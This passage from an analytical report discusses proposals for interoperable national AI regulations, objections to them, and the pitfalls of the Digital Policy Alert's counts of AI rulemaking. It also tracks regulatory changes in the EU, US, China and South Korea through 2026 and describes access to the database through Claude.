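Evenett and colleagues also explain why existing trade law doesn't solve the problem. The World Trade Organization's main rules on services forbid governments to favour one trading partner over another or, in the sectors they have opened, to favour local suppliers. A government that applies an unusual rule to everyone does neither. The Global Trade Alert's test of whether a measure favours local firms would miss such a rule for the same reason.

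They propose extending to digital services principles like those that already apply to technical standards for goods. Governments would have to base their standards on internationally recognised ones and avoid unreasonable barriers to trade. Regional digital trade agreements might help too, but the existing ones give governments so much freedom in how they implement them that rules can still differ widely. These agreements could also create rival blocs unless their members recognise each other's rules.

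The ProMarket article also suggests, more modestly, that governments borrow from each other's drafting, for instance from the Brazilian, South Korean and EU provisions on information rights. This might produce a better law, but it reduces divergence only if countries borrow the same provisions. A country that combined all three would give companies another regime to learn.

### Objections to alignment

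Companies might solve the problem themselves by following the strictest rule everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" because the EU's rules have often spread this way. It happens when companies can't afford to leave a large market and when making separate versions of a product would cost more than making one that meets the strictest rule. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Apple, which adopted USB-C ports on iPhones worldwide after the EU required them.

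Fritz and Giardini don't discuss this possibility in the article, but their coding of the rulebooks provides much of an answer. Following the strictest rule works only if that rule also satisfies all the others. For example, meeting the EU's fairness rules does not satisfy China's, and a notice sent to Brussels does not inform the authorities in Brazil. A company could try to meet every country's requirements in one product, but its costs would still rise with each new regime.

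The Brussels effect also looks weaker for AI than it did a few years ago. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025), Crum finds the AI Act too procedural and open-ended to set a global standard as the GDPR did. Bradford wrote in 2023 that AI might be the effect's next frontier, but in an interview for Capgemini Research Institute's *Navigating Tech Sovereignty in a Fractured World* (2026), she said that Europe's regulatory leadership had peaked, partly because Washington had become hostile to foreign regulation of American technology companies.

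Crum's own view challenges Fritz and Giardini in a different way. He draws on the theory of experimentalist governance, in which governments that don't know how to solve a common problem try different rules, watch the results and copy what works. On this view, some divergence is useful, and aligning rules too early could spread a mistake. Fritz and Giardini partly agree, since they reject a single rulebook and want governments to learn from each other. But they also call interoperability urgent because AI rulemaking is still young, which is when an experimentalist would most want variety. Governments also need evidence about results to learn from experiments, and while the DPA and Clairk can show that Brazil and South Korea wrote different information rights, they can't show which version helps people more.

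Alignment could also lower protection. If governments recognised each other's rules unconditionally, a company could comply with the weakest and sell everywhere. Lancieri and colleagues warn that companies may play governments off against each other in a race to the bottom. In *How Europe Can Expand Digital Trade to Challenge Big Tech's Anti-Regulatory Push*, Stienon (2025) accuses the Trump administration of using trade policy to extract concessions for American companies. One safeguard is a minimum standard. The Völkerrechtsblog post suggests following EU privacy law, which recognises foreign rules that offer adequate protection. Fritz and Giardini don't say what minimum they would want for AI, so their proposal does not answer this objection.

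### Progress since 2024

The ProMarket article remains Fritz's fullest public argument for interoperable AI rules. Giardini returned to the theme in his July 2025 talk in Geneva, where he listed insufficient coordination and cross-border spillovers among the challenges for digital policy in general.

The idea has become common. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, warns that incompatible rules could raise compliance costs and weaken governance. A UN discussion in July 2026, *Safe, secure and trustworthy AI*, included the compatibility of national approaches among its themes. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2026) wrote a full report on the subject, *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, for CEIMIA, an AI research centre in Montreal. CEIMIA's summary, *Policy Brief* (2026), describes fragmentation and confusion caused by an accelerating flow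 of new laws and frameworks. Google's philanthropic arm paid for the full report, and Google would benefit from lower compliance costs.

Practical progress has been slower. The European Commission drafted guidance and a template for reporting serious AI incidents, and closed its consultation on them in November 2025, according to King & Spalding's *EU UK AI Round Up December 2025* (2025). The template standardises reports only within the EU unless other governments copy it. The EU and Canada signed a memorandum of understanding on AI in late 2025, as Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2025) reported. In Southeast Asia, a regional agreement on the digital economy covers AI, data flows and cybersecurity, according to Tech Policy Press' *Closing the Gaps in AI Interoperability*.

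Mutual recognition, the stricter test from 2023, has proved the hardest to achieve. NYU DRI's *Who Writes the Digital Rules, Wins the Future* (2025) attributes the lack of an EU-US agreement on digital rules to ideological differences and the Trump administration's dislike of long, detailed negotiations. In April 2026, the Völkerrechtsblog post was still proposing that governments create mutual recognition of AI rules.

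## What the database shows about AI rulemaking, 2021 to 2026

Fritz and Giardini base their case for coordination partly on the speed of AI rulemaking. In their ProMarket article, they write that governments are regulating AI "at full speed but in blind flight", and cite a count from the DPA as support. The team has published several such counts, but they differ in their units and start dates, and none shows whether the rules are getting stricter.

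### The published totals

By 2023 the database had recorded over 3,800 changes across all digital policy since its launch in 2021, according to DSI's *The Digital Policy Alert*, a page of the University of Zurich's Digital Society Initiative. In July 2025 Giardini told an audience in Geneva that the database had recently passed 10,000 interventions. In a newsletter early the next year, Digital Policy Alert (2026) advertised more than 23,000.

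The last figure is almost certainly a count of events, the dated steps within interventions. Otherwise the team would have more than doubled five years of work in about eight months. The Civic Tech Field Guide's total for events is also almost the same. The web addresses of the entries, which contain a number for each change, are further evidence. The September 2026 *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026) links to changes numbered up to about 21,600. If the website numbers its entries in sequence, it can't have held 23,000 changes six months earlier.

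Five totals for AI appeared in 2024. The first two come from short papers by Fritz and Giardini, the third from the full report on the eleven rulebooks, the fourth is the ProMarket count, and the fifth comes from IMD's *AI compliance is a strategy problem*, an article Giardini wrote alone.

| Published | Total | What the team counted | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April 2024 | Over 600 | AI-related policy developments | Since 2021 |
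| 3 May 2024 | Over 600 | AI regulation and enforcement developments | Since January 2021 |
| 27 June 2024 | Over 600 | Regulatory developments targeting AI providers | Since January 2023 |
| 2024 (ProMarket) | Over 450 | Policy and enforcement developments targeting AI providers | Past year |
| 19 August 2024 | Over 440 | Regulatory developments affecting AI | Past year |

The two yearly figures agree well enough, given that they probably cover slightly different months. The start dates of the other three figures are harder to reconcile. At 450 a year, the total would have grown by about 75 between the first short paper and the full report, so both dates could be right if the team had recorded very little about AI in 2021 and 2022. One of the dates could also be a mistake.

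How sharply rulemaking seems to have accelerated depends heavily on when the record starts. Suppose the database listed 600 developments at the end of June 2024, and 450 of them fell in the preceding twelve months, or about 38 a month. The other 150 came before July 2023. If the record starts in January 2021, those 150 cover 30 months, or five a month, and the pace later rose more than sevenfold. If it starts in January 2023, they cover six months, or 25 a month, and the pace rose by half. Only the first increase would be large enough to call an explosion.

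The word "developments" adds to the uncertainty, because it isn't one of the database's units. It could mean either interventions or events.

### What the counts include

Giardini's article for IMD breaks the 440 developments down by government. The United States had 171, the European Union and its member states 99, and the United Kingdom 56, together almost three-quarters of the total. China isn't among the top three, although it had three binding AI regulations by then and the United States had no general AI law.

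Differences in how openly governments make law probably explain part of this. A bill introduced by an American legislator is an official document that an analyst can record, even if it has no chance of passing. A ministry that drafts a regulation in private leaves much less to count before it publishes the rule.

The counts also depend on how analysts split up a text. The European Parliament voted on the AI Act on 13 March 2024, and Digital Policy Alert lists that one vote several times, for instance under testing requirements and again under the monitoring of systems after their release. UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which its General Conference adopted in November 2021, appears as a single change with a long list of countries as implementers. The AI Act is the more consequential text, so its higher count seems fair, but the count comes from the number of topics in the Act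 and not from its force. In July 2026 Indonesia closed a consultation on the format of annual reports by AI businesses and Russia's president signed a law on the development of AI, each of which counts as at least one development.

The AI totals include enforcement as well as rules. Giardini's examples are California's suspension of a permit for the self-driving car company Cruise and the investigations that data protection authorities opened after the launch of ChatGPT. An investigation of a chatbot under an old privacy law therefore counts as an AI development, even if no legislature has written a new rule. This may be why data governance and consumer protection are among the most common policy areas in the tracker but come up less often in the eleven rulebooks.

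Wider coverage also distorts comparisons over time. The February 2025 handbook mentions more than 50 markets, and *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Taha, 2026) reports over 60 jurisdictions by November 2026. Measuring the pace of rulemaking would require counting only the countries and instruments that the team has followed from the start.

American state legislatures introduced about 1,200 AI-related bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). These independent figures support the general claim of a surge in activity. But only about one bill in eight passed, so activity can be a misleading measure of law. The DPA counted far fewer American developments, 171, even though it included federal action. Its count covers an earlier year, which may explain some of the gap, but the team probably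 also leaves out many state bills that mention AI only in passing.

### Are governments loosening or tightening their rules?

By early 2026 several observers thought that AI regulation was in retreat. Loring and Ramsden (2026), of the American law firm Jones Walker, wrote that governments had gone from rapidly expanding their AI rules to delaying, rolling back or reconsidering some of them. *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic*, published by the Heinrich Böll Stiftung, a political foundation close to Germany's Greens, made a similar case about the United States and the EU.

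The DPA's totals can't confirm or refute this, because the DPA counts a law that weakens a rule as one more development. The older Global Trade Alert is better at recording the direction of a change. Global Trade Alert (2026) reports that 425 of 426 trade defence measures affecting China since 2023 carry the evaluation "harmful". The DPA has no equivalent label for AI rules. Creating one would be hard, because analysts would have to decide, for example, whether a lighter reporting duty for small companies is good or bad, and for whom.

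The best evidence on direction from the DPA is therefore its monthly roundup for the website Tech Policy Press. Maria Buza, who coordinates the monitoring team, writes it with colleagues, including Giardini for the May 2026 edition. Fritz is not an author of the editions from May to October 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *In the spotlight* explains that the series covers the G20 countries except the United States, which had the most AI developments in the 2024 count. The analysts also select what to highlight, so a tally of loosening and tightening measures would mean little, but the roundup does describe what each measure changes.

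The EU loosened some of its AI rules and tightened others in the same law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its Council and Parliament approved the law in June 2026, postponing the AI Act's deadlines for high-risk systems, as Clifford Chance's *Tech Policy Unit Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported. The law entered into force in July. Buza and Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, write that it extends exemptions for small firms to somewhat larger ones and gives companies more access to "sandboxes", where they can test systems under a regulator's supervision. But it also extends the enforcement powers of the EU's AI Office to AI systems embedded in very large platforms and search engines. From December 2026 it bans AI systems designed to generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, if they lack adequate safeguards.

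The rest of the Act went ahead despite the postponement. Buza and Vaithyanathan reported in September that the Act's transparency rules had taken effect in August, along with the AI Office's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. In October the European Commission consulted on procedures for enforcing the Act, and Italy designated its national authorities.

China continued to add duties in July 2026, when its rules on human-like AI services took effect. They forbid providers from manipulating users through emotional dependence or offering minors a virtual partner. The internet regulator also reported that it had taken down more than 1,300 AI products after investigating AI applications from Huawei, Alibaba, DeepSeek and two other companies. South Korean legislators introduced five bills in July to amend the country's AI Basic Act and related laws. One would make it easier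 to use personal information for AI development, while others concern discrimination, disclosure by generative AI and a wider definition of high-impact AI that affects workers.

In September, some measures used stronger language. Twenty governments and the EU adopted "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", and Australia's government or a member of its parliament introduced an AI Kill Switch and Data Centre Control Bill. The call doesn't impose duties on companies by itself, and the bill may fail, so these measures mainly show what politicians want.

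US federal and state AI policy moved in opposite directions. President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order in January 2025. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a block on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump issued an order that could lead agencies to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws conflict with national policy. According to the GW commentary, that order led Colorado, Utah and Texas to roll back or narrow legislation. It did not stop California, New York or Illinois from regulating AI. The Illinois law, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is the first in the country to require independent third-party audits of AI laboratories' safety practices.

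"Retreat" fairly describes US federal policy up to mid-2026 and the EU's timetable for high-risk systems, but not policy in China, California, New York or Illinois, or the parts of the AI Act that took effect in August. Many governments seem to be easing the broad obligations they wrote first while adding narrower ones on chatbots, sexual deepfakes and the most capable models.

### What became of the eleven texts

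The texts covered by the 2024 comparison have since changed a good deal, the American ones most. The executive order is no longer in force, and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights came from the previous administration. The standards institute NIST still maintains its voluntary risk framework, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, which describes the law as of 15 August 2026. Binding American rules now come largely from the states, whose laws the 2024 study did not code.

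Of the four bills, South Korea's had the clearest outcome, a comprehensive AI statute. Canada's bill lapsed when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued in January 2025. Brazil's Senate passed a revised bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house. Legislators can rewrite a bill several times before it becomes law, so the coding for Brazil or Argentina needs checking against the current text before use.

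The EU AI Act became law, but the Omnibus added a prohibition and changed the Act's requirements for the registration, design, quality and cybersecurity of high-risk systems. The team tagged all these subjects in 2024, so the EU's percentages would need a new count. China's rules have lasted best. In July 2026 the regulator published its eighteenth batch of registered deep synthesis algorithms and a list of generative AI services on mobile phones, which shows that officials still apply at least two of the three regulations. The new rules on human-like AI would still add to the Chinese total, though.

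The comparison is therefore out of date as a guide to current law in at least the United States, Canada, South Korea and the EU. The DPA's publication list for December 2025 to April 2026 contains monthly roundups and reports on trade, online safety, Swiss platform regulation and African data protection, but no new comparison of AI rulebooks.

The taxonomy has dated less than the percentages. For instance, New York's recent AI law requires incident reporting, which the team could tag as it did in 2024. The difference between Chinese and European labels for AI content also matters more to companies now that the EU's transparency rules apply.

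The third layer, differences in the detail of a requirement, also helps in judging claims that AI laws are converging. The GW commentary argues that the laws of California, New York and Illinois, together with a draft federal bill of June 2026, bring American regulation closer to the EU's. Both the federal draft and the EU's AI Act define who is responsible, require safety checks before release and oblige companies to report serious incidents. But the federal draft would require an independent assessor, while the EU, according to the commentary, lets manufacturers declare their own compliance. A company could therefore have to do separate work to comply with each, even if the two looked alike in a table of requirements.

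### Access through Claude

Since early 2026, users have been able to question the database through Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to the newsletter that announced the service, Claude searches the DPA for relevant interventions and writes an answer that cites the government responsible, the economic activity, the dates and the official source. Claude connects to the database through an MCP server, a program that lets an AI model query an outside database using a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. In November 2026, Buza and Taha still listed the server among the DPA's tools.

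The Global Trade Alert announced the same kind of connection on 17 March 2026. One of its test questions was how many sanctions governments had adopted over Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The answer was 610 interventions by about 40 countries, broken down by type, country and year. Filtering the website by hand to get that result would take much longer.

Analysts check each record before publication, but nobody at the Endowment checks the answers that Claude writes from those records, which the announcement calls "verified". A user who asks how many AI rules the EU has adopted could receive a total that counts the AI Act many times, with a correct citation for every entry. The example question in the newsletter is about the main trends in AI regulation around the world. To answer it, Claude would have to infer from the descriptions whether governments are tightening or loosening their rules,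 because the records have no field for this. The newsletter also appears to confuse events with interventions, which suggests that even the people who run the database can easily mix up its units.

Both announcements offered the connection free during a test period, with professional subscriptions and enterprise licences to follow in April 2026, but neither gave a price. The Global Trade Alert said the income would support the Endowment's monitoring. In July 2025 Giardini had described the DPA simply as free. The announced charges were for the Claude connection, and in November 2026 Buza and Taha wrote that readers could still access, filter and download the full dataset and sign up for free notifications.
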